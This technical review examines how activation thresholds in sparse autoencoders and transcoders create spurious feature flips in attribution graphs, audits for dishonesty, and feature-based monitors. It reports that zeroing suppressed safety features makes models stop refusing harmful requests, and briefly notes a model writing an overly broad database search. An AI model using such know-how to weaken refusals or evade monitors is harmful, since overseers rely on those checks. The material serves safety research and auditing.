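On the TopK pairs, zeroing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for an average of 73 to 84% of the squared change in values. The value of a feature that switched typically moved 6 to 10 times as far as its score. The errors are medians.

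Removing a feature completely is a large edit, so flips are unsurprising, but even lowering a feature's value by 10% changed the next active set in 19 to 25% of cases.

The ReLU pair flipped features almost as often, but those flips accounted for only 5% of the change, because a ReLU feature is already close to zero when it switches. Counting flips would therefore make both kinds of SAE look unstable, while adding up changes in value would single out TopK. The two releases also differ in software, amount of training and length of training texts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule. The ReLU SAE also had about 87 active features per token, compared with 16 for the TopK SAEs, so each ablation removed a smaller part of the token's description. Still, the gap between 5% for ReLU and 80% for TopK is consistent with how the two rules work.

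### The margin graph

Li's correction adds the predicted change to every later score, including those of inactive features, and then applies the TopK rule again. In the three-feature example, this gives exactly the right values, 5.5, 0 and 3.1. Li calls the result a margin graph and proves that it is exact whenever the computation between the two layers is linear along the ablation. Any remaining error comes from curvature, meaning that the derivatives change as the ablation proceeds.

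On layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, the margin graph lowered the median error from 0.739 to 0.121. It needs the scores of inactive features, but those scores are not enough on their own because the cutoff moves when scores change. Li also tested a version that kept every score but compared it with the old cutoff. Across ablations that removed a feature, halved it or lowered it by 10%, this version had an error of 0.516, compared with 0.564 for the attribution graph and 0.033 for the margin graph. With the old cutoff, the lowest active feature drops out after the slightest fall in its score, even if no other feature has overtaken it.

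The margin alone is a poor guide to which features will become active. Li tested several methods for identifying these features, giving each method the correct number to pick. Choosing the inactive features closest to the cutoff was right 43% of the time, and choosing those with the largest predicted increase was right 3% of the time. Ranking features by their predicted scores, which combines the two, was right 85% of the time. An auditor can therefore use a list of small margins to see which features are at risk, but which ones flip also depends on what changed.

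Li's theory can also identify features that should not flip. A feature's predicted state is safe if its predicted margin is larger than the possible error in its own score plus the largest possible error among the features on the other side of the cutoff. These possible errors depend on how sharply the layer curves, which Li could only estimate. In Li's test, about 668 million predicted states passed this check, and all were correct. Depending on the SAEs, 59 to 87% of all the states tested passed, but most of those belong to features far from the cutoff. Among the features predicted to be active, only 32 to 57% passed.

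The margin graph is of little practical use at present. When Li removed all 16 active features at once on the main pair, the margin graph's error was 0.670, slightly worse than the attribution graph's 0.631. It is also slower than recomputing the layer exactly. For 48 ablations at one position, it took 10.3 milliseconds on an A100 chip, compared with 2.9 milliseconds for exact recomputation. It is mainly useful for diagnosing the attribution graph's error, since it shows that for single ablations the derivatives are fairly good and most of the error comes from the frozen active set.

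### Writing the values back into the model

Li tested layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M and found that more accurate feature values gave worse predictions of what the model does, contrary to what one would expect.

The task was subject-verb agreement. Each prompt, such as "The author near the cabinets", stopped where the verb would come. Li measured how much higher the model scored the correct verb form than the incorrect one, in logits (the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens). Li then changed one active feature at layer 3 and recorded how much this difference changed. In a separate run without that edit, Li replaced the feature values at layer 4 with the predicted ones and let the model continue. A good prediction should change the difference by the same amount as the layer 3 edit did.

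Li used 200 test prompts with 16 active features each, and set each feature to 0, 0.5 and 0.9 times its value. Of these 9,600 interventions, Li kept the 4,893 that changed the logit difference by at least 0.034.

| Feature values written back at layer 4 | Mean error in logits |
|---|---|
| Attribution graph | 0.146 |
| Attribution graph plus randomly chosen new features | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
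| Exact values from the real intervention | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

The margin graph's error was almost twice the attribution graph's and higher than the error from predicting no change. The three errors ranked the same way at all three intervention strengths. Li added this test after the main results but set the success criteria before seeing the outcome, and the margin graph did not meet them.

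Writing back the exact feature values did worse than predicting no change, even though those values contain no prediction error. Better predictions therefore could not have fixed the problem. The correct feature values, when written back on their own, misrepresent what the ablation did to the model.

### The reconstruction residual

The write-back leaves out a change in the reconstruction residual, the part of the activation vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If $\mathbf{y}$ is the later activation vector, $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ its reconstruction and $\mathbf{r}$ the residual, then $\mathbf{y} = \hat{\mathbf{y}} + \mathbf{r}$, and an ablation changes both parts:

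$$\Delta\mathbf{y} = \Delta\hat{\mathbf{y}} + \Delta\mathbf{r}$$

Li's write-back changed $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ but kept the residual from before the intervention.

This matters because a flip moves the reconstruction by an amount that hardly depends on the size of the intervention. When one feature replaces another at a cutoff of about $\theta$,

$$\Delta\hat{\mathbf{y}} \approx \theta\,(\mathbf{d}_{\text{in}} - \mathbf{d}_{\text{out}})$$

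where the two directions belong to the feature that enters and the one that leaves. In the earlier example, the cutoff was 3.1. If the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the swap moves the reconstruction by about 4.4. Suppose the model's own activation vector moved by only 0.6. Then the residual must have moved by at least 3.8, mostly in the direction that undoes the swap.

On the five TopK pairs, the reconstruction change due to flipped features alone was typically 1.25 to 1.72 times as long as the whole change in the model's activation vector. Yet its component in the direction of the model's change was only 21 to 29% as long as that change. The residual cancelled the excess. On the ReLU pair, the flipped features' part was only 0.045 times as long as the model's change, so there was little to cancel.

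This suggests that many flips are changes in the SAE's description rather than in the model. The next layer takes $\mathbf{y}$ as its input, and $\mathbf{y}$ changes smoothly. When a feature enters the active set, the SAE moves part of $\mathbf{y}$ from the residual into the reconstruction, and the sum stays nearly the same. Results from the agreement task also support this interpretation. The features that the margin graph added accounted for only 8% of the interventions' effect on the verb. Adding just these features to the attribution graph's values raised its error from 0.146 to 0.247, more than adding random features did.

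However, 21 to 29% is still above zero. Features enter partly because the ablation raised their scores, so a flip can reflect a real change but greatly overstate its size.

One task on Pythia-70M isn't enough to show how widely this result applies. The model has six layers, and its SAEs represent each token with only 16 features. Choosing between "is" and "are" may depend on a few strong features, while a decision to deceive someone could depend on several weak ones near the cutoff. Li prepared a second task, continuing a repeated sequence of words, but left it out because the model gave the right word a higher probability on only 44% of the trial prompts.

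The test also penalises any prediction that contains jumps, because it always holds the residual fixed. When Li wrote back the exact values together with the residual from the real intervention, the error necessarily vanished, because the two add up to the model's own activation vector. So the experiment shows that feature values can mislead without their residual, but it can't show that the concepts behind the flipped features have no influence. A more direct test of whether the cutoff marks anything special in the model would move the activation vector gradually along a borderline feature's direction and check whether behaviour changes faster at the cutoff than on either side of it.

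Leaving out the residual causes larger errors over longer paths. On layers 3 to 5 of Pythia-70M, Li decoded the changes in the middle layer's features, passed them through the next layer and predicted the features after that. Even when the middle layer's feature values were exact, the error was 0.996, about the same as predicting no change. The error was 0.053 when Li used derivatives to carry the whole activation change through both layers and applied the cutoff only at the end. A multi-step explanation that treats the active features as the only thing passed between layers can therefore be badly wrong, even if every list of features is correct.

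### Graphs from different training seeds

An SAE starts training from random numbers, and the seed determines which ones. Researchers often compare graphs from two SAEs with different seeds, hoping that a real mechanism will appear in both. Li trained eight pairs of TopK SAEs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, each with 16,384 features, 32 of them active per token. In six pairs, the two SAEs had different seeds. In the other two pairs, both SAEs started from the same numbers but saw the training data in a different order.

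Few features matched one to one. At layer 3, about 20% of the features in one SAE had a near copy in an SAE trained with another seed, well above the share in the pruning study by Borobia and colleagues. Li's figure rose during training, so a low match rate may partly reflect short training.

A graph can still carry over from one SAE to another if several features in the second together match one feature in the first. Li wrote each feature of one SAE as a weighted sum of up to 32 features from the other and used these sums to rebuild the first SAE's graph. For the features active in the first SAE, this recovered 85% of the graph, measured by squared link strength, but it used the second SAE's features whether or not they were active. When Li kept only the second SAE's own active features, as an ordinary attribution graph does, recovery fell to 47%. For the pair with the same starting point,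 it fell from 85% to 51%.

Most of the lost part was in inactive features relatively close to the cutoff. Adding back the tenth of inactive features nearest the cutoff recovered 73% of the drop, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%. Li concludes that the lost part lies "just below the cutoff", but this may overstate how close it is. A tenth of the inactive features is about 1,600 per token, or 50 times the number of active ones, and many of them may need a large change in score to become active. The result therefore doesn't show that a tiny disturbance would restore the lost part.

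Li also found that when a feature was active in one SAE and had a near copy in the other, the copy was active at the same position 84% of the time. Monitors based on the two features would therefore disagree at about one in six of the positions where the first feature is active. Some of these disagreements may be threshold artifacts, because the copies have slightly different encoder rows and compete with different features.

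### What carries over to transcoder graphs

Li tested only SAEs on the residual stream, but the attribution graphs Anthropic has used in its audits are built on transcoders. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained cross-layer transcoders on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each feature in these transcoders reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later ones. To build a graph, they replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder and add error terms for whatever it fails to reproduce. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, so each feature's score is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the error terms in this construction are specific to one input, so the result is guaranteed to match the original model only on that input.

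Two sources of error in Li's study are therefore present here too. The graph includes only active features, and ablating a feature doesn't change the error terms, which correspond to the reconstruction residual. These transcoders use JumpReLU, so a feature that turns on still jumps from zero to at least its threshold. If a transcoder feature turns on or off while the real MLP's output changes smoothly, the error term must change to make up the difference.

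Flips may be less common than with TopK, though, because an ablation can't flip a JumpReLU feature just by raising a competitor's score. Li's percentages don't measure how many transcoder features are close enough to their thresholds to flip.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that leaving inactive features out of a graph can hide part of a mechanism. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. To explain why the model makes up an answer, we need to know why the "can't answer" features were off, but a graph of active features doesn't include them. They suggest looking for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active. Li's margin graph is a way to find such features, at least between neighbouring layers.

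Ameisen and colleagues also tested their graphs by ablating features in the original model. This matters because, as *DifFRACT* (2026) points out for graphs of an image model, an experiment inside the replacement model agrees with the graph by definition. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of the ablation. This is good evidence that the graphs identify important links among features that were already active. But the test divided each effect by the later feature's original value, which is impossible for a feature that started at zero, so it provides little evidence about features that become active only after the ablation.

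Another test by Ameisen and colleagues does allow new features to become active. They made the same change in the original model and in the replacement model, with the error terms held fixed, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over more layers, they differed more, especially in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the cause is a normalisation step that the replacement model holds fixed. Li's results suggest that jumps in newly active features, with no matching change in the error terms, could also contribute, but the published tests don't separate these explanations.

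Neither study measured how often an ablation moves transcoder features into or out of the active set, or how much of the total change in feature values comes from those features. Saving every encoder score before and after each ablation would make both straightforward to measure.

ReLU transcoders don't have the jump. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, trained them to capture how a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model changed when it learned to reason at length. They used attribution graphs to find about 5,600 features, 2.5% of the total, behind hesitation words such as "wait", and then removed those features from the transcoders. Responses became less than half as long, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the features in the original reasoning model also shortened its responses, with only a slight loss of accuracy.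 This evidence is much less exposed to threshold artifacts than a list of features that switched off in a later layer, because the final measurement is the length of the model's answers.

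## How flips become false findings

A list of features that differ between two conditions can mislead an auditor in three ways. A feature may have flipped even though the model hardly changed. A feature unrelated to the behaviour may differ by chance. And the model may be using a concept whose feature is inactive. Statistical tests guard only against chance differences, because a flip caused by a tiny change can be perfectly repeatable, and a feature value of zero doesn't show that the concept is absent from the model.

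### Comparing two active sets

Suppose an auditor has a model answer a question honestly and then dishonestly, and lists the features that are active in only one of the answers. In the honest answer, 100 features are active, and 12 of them score within 10% of their thresholds, about the share Karne found on Gemma-3-27B. The second prompt shifts all scores slightly, and half of the 12 switch off. Half is a reasonable guess, since *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* reports that 61.8% of the features nearest their thresholds switched off after a paraphrase in the JumpReLU SAE it tested.

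If six other features just below their thresholds switch on, the auditor's list has 12 entries and the overlap between the active sets is 94/106, or 0.89. This can happen without any change in the model's honesty. If four concepts also really disappear in the dishonest answer and four new ones appear, the list grows to 20 entries, of which 12, or 60%, are threshold artifacts.

Sorting the list by the size of the change may make it worse, because thresholds differ widely. In the Gemma-3-27B SAE, if a feature with a threshold of 5,000 has its score fall from 5,010 to 4,990, its value drops from 5,010 to 0, while a typical feature whose concept disappears entirely may lose only 520. The artifact then goes to the top of the list. Dividing each value by the feature's threshold would rank the real change higher, at about 1.5 compared with 1.002 for the artifact, but the auditor would need to know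 the thresholds.

Averaging over many prompts cancels out flips in random directions, but not flips caused by a small, steady shift. Suppose a feature's scores have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts and are centred on its threshold, so it is active on 50% of prompts. If the dishonest condition raises every score by 0.25, the feature is active on 60%. With 1,000 prompts per condition, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 100,000 comparisons.

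The same shift in a feature centred three standard deviations above its threshold raises its active share from 99.87% to 99.94%, which the auditor would never notice. The test selected the feature that happened to be near its threshold, and the tiny p-value is evidence only that the shift is real. A comparison of average encoder scores would show the same change of 0.25 in both features.

The features that change state may also have the least reliable labels. When Bolik and colleagues compared nouns with and without an adjective, the labels of features that dropped out predicted those features' activity slightly less well than the labels of features that stayed. They also tested on Gemma 3 270M whether the overlap between active sets reflects similarity in meaning. Overlap was no better than the cosine similarity of the raw activations at sorting words into human categories such as birds.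 It was also essentially unrelated to people's judgements of typicality, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. A low overlap therefore doesn't establish that two texts mean different things to the model, let alone to a person.

### Inactive features and absent concepts

An auditor may also draw a conclusion from a feature that is missing from both sets. In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) point out that a transcoder feature can be inactive either because nothing in the input drives it or because other active features hold it below its threshold even though the input drives it. They call the second kind of feature suppressed.

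A feature's encoder score adds up contributions from active features in earlier layers, as in an attribution graph, and these contributions can be negative. Suppose two features each have a threshold of 4. One receives a single contribution of +0.5, so its score is 0.5. The other receives +9 from some features and −8 from others, so its score is 1. Both features are inactive, but only the second had strong evidence for its concept.

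A suppressed feature can be well below its threshold. The second feature is 3 below, so a list of features with small margins would leave it out. When a score is just below the threshold, the feature's direction is still present in the activation vector, and later layers can use it. Suppression mostly removes that direction because negative contributions cancel the positive ones, although the parts of the model that detected the concept may still affect the output by other routes.

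Swain and Dutta looked for suppressed features that matter for safety in five Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each candidate feature, they measured how well the model's state aligns with the feature's encoder row, how much active features push the candidate down, and how often the model stops refusing harmful requests when the candidate is set to zero. Setting the feature to zero significantly reduced refusals for 78 to 100% of the 50 candidates in each model. When a model went from refusing a request to complying with it, the suppression of the highest-ranked features rose two to four times, and their activity fell by up to 80%.

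This is good evidence that safety features can be suppressed, but the score may miss the most heavily suppressed ones because it measures alignment using the whole activation vector, which already includes the negative contributions. In the example above, it would give the suppressed feature an alignment of 1 rather than 9. Adding up the positive and negative contributions separately would avoid this. Finding a few active features with negative links also isn't enough to show suppression, because feature directions overlap and almost any feature will have some.

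Anthropic noted that no concerning features were active when Claude Mythos Preview wrote an overly broad database search. In an audit like this, a zero could mean that the concept was absent, that the feature's score fell just below the threshold, or that the feature was suppressed. Encoder scores would identify a near miss, and the separate contributions to those scores would help to identify suppression.

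### Chance findings among 16,384 features

Suppose the auditor now looks for features linked to dishonesty by testing every feature in a dictionary of 16,384 at a significance level of 0.001. If none of them has any real link, the expected number that pass is

$$16{,}384 \times 0.001 \approx 16$$

Each of the 16 features will have a label, and a few labels may sound relevant. In practice there will be somewhat fewer than 16, because features that are active on only a few texts can't reach such a low p-value. But repeating the search over ten layers raises the number to about 160.

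If 50 features have a real link and the test finds 40 of them, the list has about 56 entries, and 29% of them are false. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the risk of even one false finding to 5%, the test would have to require a p-value below 0.000003 for each feature. This removes nearly all chance findings but also many real but weak ones.

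The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings on the list. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th p-value is at most $iq/m$, and lists the features with the $i$ lowest p-values. Here $m$ is the number of tests and $q$ is the acceptable share of false findings. For a list of 56 features out of 16,384 and a $q$ of 10%, the 56th p-value would have to be at most 0.00034, about a third of the original level.

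Such a correction is needed even when the labels are plausible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience experiment in which researchers showed pictures of people in social situations to a dead salmon. Standard analyses of the brain scans found regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper reports that SAEs, and even causal analyses, can likewise produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It recommends testing each finding against an explicit alternative explanation.

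A finding can remain significant after correction for multiple testing and still depend on the dictionary. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word and its variants, so it is clear what the features represent. They removed such features in 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. In 178 of these, the drop in the model's score for the word was significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

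But the size and persistence of the effect varied more between families of SAEs than between model sizes within a family. With the Llama Scope SAEs, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank among the model's predictions 96 to 98% of the time, as if the rest of the model's activity could replace the missing feature. The selection rule alone didn't explain the difference, so the likely cause is how the SAEs were trained. Whether a claim that a model needs a certain feature holds may therefore depend on which SAE is used.

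### Testing features against fake copies

Model-X knockoffs are another way to limit the false discovery rate. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) used them to look for features linked to whether a film review is positive or negative. The search used 4,096 labelled sentences and covered an SAE with 32,768 features on layer 3 of Pythia-70M.

The method creates a fake copy, or knockoff, of every feature. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but they carry no extra information about the label. The procedure has three further steps:

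1. Fit one model that predicts the label from all the real features and all the knockoffs.
2. For each feature, subtract the size of the knockoff's weight from the size of the real feature's weight. Call the result $W_j$.
3. Find the lowest cutoff $t$ that satisfies the condition below, and select every feature with $W_j \ge t$.

$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j\ge t\}}\;\le\; q$$

For a feature with no link to the label, the real version and the knockoff are equally likely to get the larger weight. The number of features below $-t$ therefore estimates how many unlinked features are above $t$.

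Enkhbayar set $q$ to 0.1 and selected 129 of 512 features. The formula implies that at most 11 features can have been as far on the negative side, since 12/129 is below 0.1 and 13/129 is above. On average, at most about 13 of the 129 would then be false findings.

That guarantee holds only if the knockoffs closely resemble the real features. Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a Gaussian distribution, which almost never produces an exact zero, while SAE features are zero on many texts and positive on others. The two can therefore be told apart even without the label, so the 10% limit is only approximate. The size of the error is unknown, but a test on artificial labels with known links to the features would measure it.

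Enkhbayar also concludes that about 75% of the 512 features represent noise or spurious correlations. This doesn't follow, because a feature can also fail when the sample is too small or when another feature carries the same information. Enkhbayar describes features with strongly negative $W_j$ as misleading, but some negative values are expected by chance under the method.

For safety work, the bigger limitation may be how the 512 features were chosen. To have more sentences than features, Enkhbayar kept only the features with the highest average activity, which would normally exclude a feature for a rare kind of misbehaviour. Knockoffs also don't filter out threshold artifacts. If a tiny shift in score makes a feature switch on more often in negative reviews, the link is statistically real, so the feature would probably pass.

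### Null features and ablation

Researchers can also check a test by giving it candidates that should fail. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) did this with TopK SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, with 32 active features per token. It linked each feature to the next token most overrepresented when the feature was active. A feature passed if that token was more than four times as common as usual.

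For each layer, the study used four null features: a random direction, a real feature's direction with its coordinates shuffled, a noisy copy of a real feature, and a feature that was almost never active. All 16 failed, as they should, but they were easy to reject. The noisy copies were meant to resemble real features, yet their tokens were only 1.0 to 1.2 times as common as usual, compared with 137 to 187 times for the originals. The test could still accept more convincing false features.

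The study then took the 150 highest-scoring features from each layer and tested whether they affected the model. It removed each feature's contribution on new text and measured the increase in prediction error, both where the linked token came next ($\Delta L_C$) and everywhere else ($\Delta L_{\neg C}$). A feature had support if its removal hurt the linked token more:

$$S_f=\frac{\Delta L_C-\Delta L_{\neg C}}{\text{standard error of the difference}} > 1.96, \qquad \Delta L_C>0$$

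Of the 405 features that could be tested, 45% had support from ablation, compared with 0.5% of control features that were active about as often and as strongly. The 45% figure varied by layer, from 24% to 58%. The original score therefore helps identify which features matter, but more than half of the tested features that passed it had no support from ablation.

Another 191 features dropped out because their token was too rare in the new text. Of these, 118 had strong-looking links to the same token, the "send" in "Townsend". Those links came from a single article in which the token occurred 140 times, and it never occurred in the text used for the ablation test. If all 191 count as unsupported, the share with support falls from 45% to 31%.

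The ablation test can miss real effects, so a link without support isn't necessarily false. To check the test's sensitivity, the study removed directions that should strongly affect the linked token. The test detected 90% of these in Pythia-160M, where it supported the links for 40% of the real features and none of the controls. In Pythia-410M, removing the direction often hurt other tokens more than the linked one, in 93% of cases at one layer, so the check could not validate the test there. Adding a feature where it was normally silent supported the link for 65% of the features, and 30% had no support from either intervention.

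The study's plan changed after its first results, which is a reason for caution, but the first version gave a similar 46% for the real features and 7% for the controls. Predicting one particular token is also a much simpler role than taking part in deception, so the study doesn't show that 45% of features labelled "deception" would pass a comparable test.

### From a discovery score to an effect

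High-scoring features often lack the expected effect, and Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that the problem goes beyond small samples. Researchers usually find features by how their activity varies with a behaviour, using correlations, differences in averages or trained classifiers. These scores measure activity on ordinary prompts. Ablating or amplifying a feature can push the model into states that ordinary prompts never produce, and the scores generally don't determine what happens there.

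In a simple example, two coordinates are always equal on ordinary prompts, but the model's output depends only on the second. A feature that reads the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, yet changing that coordinate alone doesn't change the output. Testing more ordinary prompts wouldn't reveal this, because the two coordinates are equal on all of them.

For someone with access to the model's weights, the solution is to use its derivatives. If an intervention adds $\Delta(\mathbf{x})$ to the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, and $F$ is the output of interest, the average effect is approximately

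$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(\mathbf{x})\cdot\nabla F(\mathbf{x})\big]$$

Guo and colleagues compared derivative-based estimates with predictions from linear probes on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B. When they ablated single features, the derivatives correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97% of cases, while the probes did so in 17 to 35%.

The probes appear to do worse than guessing partly because of how the study scored them. Each probe read only the last token, so it predicted no effect for features active only on earlier tokens, and the study counted these predictions as wrong. On GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had an appreciable effect according to the derivatives but a probe prediction close to zero. Even so, an auditor who used these probes would have made the same mistakes.

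In one example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the top feature on the discovery list barely changed that probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though the edit was a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

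The derivatives don't remove the effect of the threshold. For an ablation, the edit $\Delta(\mathbf{x})$ is minus the feature's value times its decoder direction, so its size jumps when the score crosses the threshold, even though the model responds smoothly to the edit. An ablation can therefore correctly measure the effect of a large edit even when the difference between two prompts was tiny.

### Feature 3818 in a medical model

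A study of chest X-rays shows how this can complicate an otherwise careful finding. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested whether medical AI models give the same yes-or-no answer when someone rewords a question about an image. Their benchmark has 26,850 questions and 92,856 paraphrases. They examined the internals of one model, MedGemma 4B, using 158 cases in which a paraphrase had reversed its answer.

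Sadanandan and Behzadan compared the original question with the paraphrase at the last token of each, using a public JumpReLU SAE with 16,384 features on layer 17. Feature 3818 stood out, rising by 268 from almost nothing in one case. It was much more active on formal questions than on casual ones, with a value of 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?". Two questions containing the word "evidence" also differed, with 342 for the formal one and 68 for the casual one, so the feature doesn't simply detect that word. They interpret it as a feature for formal phrasing, which makes the model more cautious.

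To test whether the feature caused the reversals, they patched the model's activity. With $f$ for the feature's value and $\mathbf{d}$ for its decoder direction, they replaced the activation vector on the paraphrase with

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{patched}}=\mathbf{x}_{\text{para}}-\Delta f\,\mathbf{d}, \qquad \Delta f=f_{\text{para}}-f_{\text{orig}}$$

On average, this recovered 44.8% of the change in the model's preference between "yes" and "no". It restored the original answer in 23 of the 158 cases. Setting the feature to zero on every question reduced the share of questions with a reversed answer from 15.6% to 10.8%, but also lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

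Chance is an unlikely explanation for the feature's link to reversals. The change in feature 3818 had a correlation of 0.71 with the change in the model's preference, while the strongest correlation among 16,384 unrelated features over 158 cases would typically be only about 0.3. Setting the feature to zero also reduced reversals from 42.4% to 33.8% on X-rays from a Spanish hospital that weren't part of the 158 cases. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for the link to reversals, but this wouldn't rule out chance by itself, because the paper doesn't mention a correction for multiple comparisons and about 16 features in a dictionary of this size would reach that level by chance.

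The patch can't rule out a threshold artifact so easily. Let $u$ be the encoder score. If the feature is inactive on the original question and active on the paraphrase, then $f_{\text{orig}}$ is zero, and

$$\Delta f = u_{\text{para}} = \underbrace{(u_{\text{para}}-u_{\text{orig}})}_{\text{change in the score}} + \underbrace{u_{\text{orig}}}_{\text{hidden by the threshold}}$$

Suppose the threshold is 250 and the score rises from 240 to 268. The score changes by 28, but the patch subtracts 268, almost ten times as much. If the direction has any influence on the answer, such a large edit could well reverse it. That would show that the direction can affect the answer, but not that the small change along it caused the original reversal.

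For feature 3818, the published values suggest that the hidden part is small. An active JumpReLU feature can't have a value below its threshold. If the value of 23 for "Big heart?" is a single reading and not an average, the threshold is below 23 and could account for less than 9% of a rise of 268. Where the patch worked least well, the feature changed by 82 on average, so the threshold could account for up to 28% of the change. The main finding probably holds, but the patch alone doesn't establish it.

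The control that would separate the two explanations is to repeat the patch with the change in the score in place of the change in the value:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{control}}=\mathbf{x}_{\text{para}}-(u_{\text{para}}-u_{\text{orig}})\,\mathbf{d}$$

If this still recovers about 45% of the change, the threshold had little effect on the result. If recovery drops sharply, the original patch worked mainly because it removed activity that was present on both questions. The encoder row and the decoder direction may differ, so a stricter version, which also needs no new data, would measure the difference between the two activation vectors along $\mathbf{d}$ itself and remove exactly that amount.

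The study's controls address other concerns. Setting a different feature with similar average activity to zero left the reversal rate almost unchanged, at 15.4%, so not every edit of this size has an effect. Applying the patch to 158 cases with consistent answers changed the model's preference by only 0.03 logits, compared with 1.31 in the reversed cases. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems, because feature 3818 probably changed less in the consistent cases, which would make the patch a smaller edit.

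Even if feature 3818 passed the stricter control, its change under paraphrasing would be correct, because the paraphrases changed the question's tone and the feature appears to track tone. The fault is in the model, because tone influences its medical answer.

### How many reported findings are artifacts

There seems to be no published count of threshold artifacts among reported findings about features. The flip rates in earlier sections can't replace that count, because the false share also depends on how much really changed, which the auditor is trying to find out. In the audit at the start of this section, the same 12 flips make up 100% of the list if nothing else changed, 60% if there were eight real changes, and 20% if there were 48. The false share of reported findings also depends on which entries people choose to report and whether they test them further.

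The closest available evidence concerns a different artifact of sparse dictionaries. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that describes two models with one shared list of feature values but gives each feature a separate decoder direction for each model. If a feature's base-model direction has close to zero length, researchers take the feature to represent a concept that chat training introduced. With the usual L1 penalty, 3,176 features looked specific to the chat model by this criterion.

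Most of the 3,176 supposedly new features weren't new. The L1 penalty increases with the length of each direction, so training can shrink a direction to zero in the base model even when the concept is present but weaker there. The base model's version of a concept can also be spread over other features. To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues calculated how much of each supposedly new feature best fitted each model's activations, separately for the part the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. A truly new feature should barely fit the base model, but most of them fitted it too well on at least one of these measures.

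These false findings came from how the crosscoder was trained, not from scores crossing a threshold, so we can't use their share to estimate how common threshold artifacts are. They do show that most of a long list of apparent differences between two models can come from the dictionary, and that researchers can detect this by checking the models' activations.

Minder and colleagues retrained the crosscoder with BatchTopK, a selection rule that has a jump but no penalty on the length of the directions, and both problems almost disappeared. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses BatchTopK for the same reason. The lengths of the directions are fixed after training, so a flip can't make a shared feature look new. But an auditor who wants to know when one of the new features is active still depends on a threshold.

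## From a feature to an alarm

A monitor has to turn thousands of feature values into one decision about a text, so a flip matters only if it changes that decision. Most monitors built on sparse features work in four steps:

1. The SAE computes the value $f_j(t)$ of each feature $j$ at each token $t$.
2. Pooling reduces a feature's values over the whole text to one number $g_j$, such as the maximum or the mean.
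3. A weighted sum combines the features into one score, $z=\sum_j w_j g_j + b$. The weights usually come from training on labelled examples. A single-feature monitor uses just one $g_j$.
4. The monitor raises an alarm if $z$ is above the alarm threshold $a$.

### Pooling over the text

A flip affects the maximum and the mean very differently. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 5, and its score on one token of a 1,000-token text rises from 4.95 to 5.05. If the feature is inactive on every other token, the maximum jumps from 0 to 5.05, while the mean rises only from 0 to about 0.005. If the feature reaches 20 on another token, the maximum stays at 20.

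With maximum pooling, dropouts tend to cancel. If a feature is active on three tokens and each activation drops out independently 24% of the time, all three drop out only 1.4% of the time. False firings accumulate instead, because one is enough to set the maximum. If a feature falsely fires on a share $p$ of tokens, independently, the chance of at least one false firing in $n$ tokens is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

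Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever a feature fires on any token in a text. If the feature fires falsely on 1 token in 10,000, and these errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 9.5% for a 1,000-token text and 63% for a 10,000-token text. To keep false alarms to 1% of 1,000-token texts, the feature could fire falsely on only about 1 token in 100,000.

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) points out that we can't calculate the rate per text from the rate per token without knowing how the firings depend on each other. If they aren't independent, the rate per text can be between $p$ and $np$, here between 0.01% and 10%. Real firings probably come in clusters, because whatever triggers a feature on one token is often still present on the next, and clustering lowers the rate per text.

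Monitoring more features raises the false alarm rate further. With the 99th-percentile cutoff that Anthropic used for Claude Mythos Preview, each feature would flag about 1% of ordinary transcripts. Twenty independent features would together flag about 18%.

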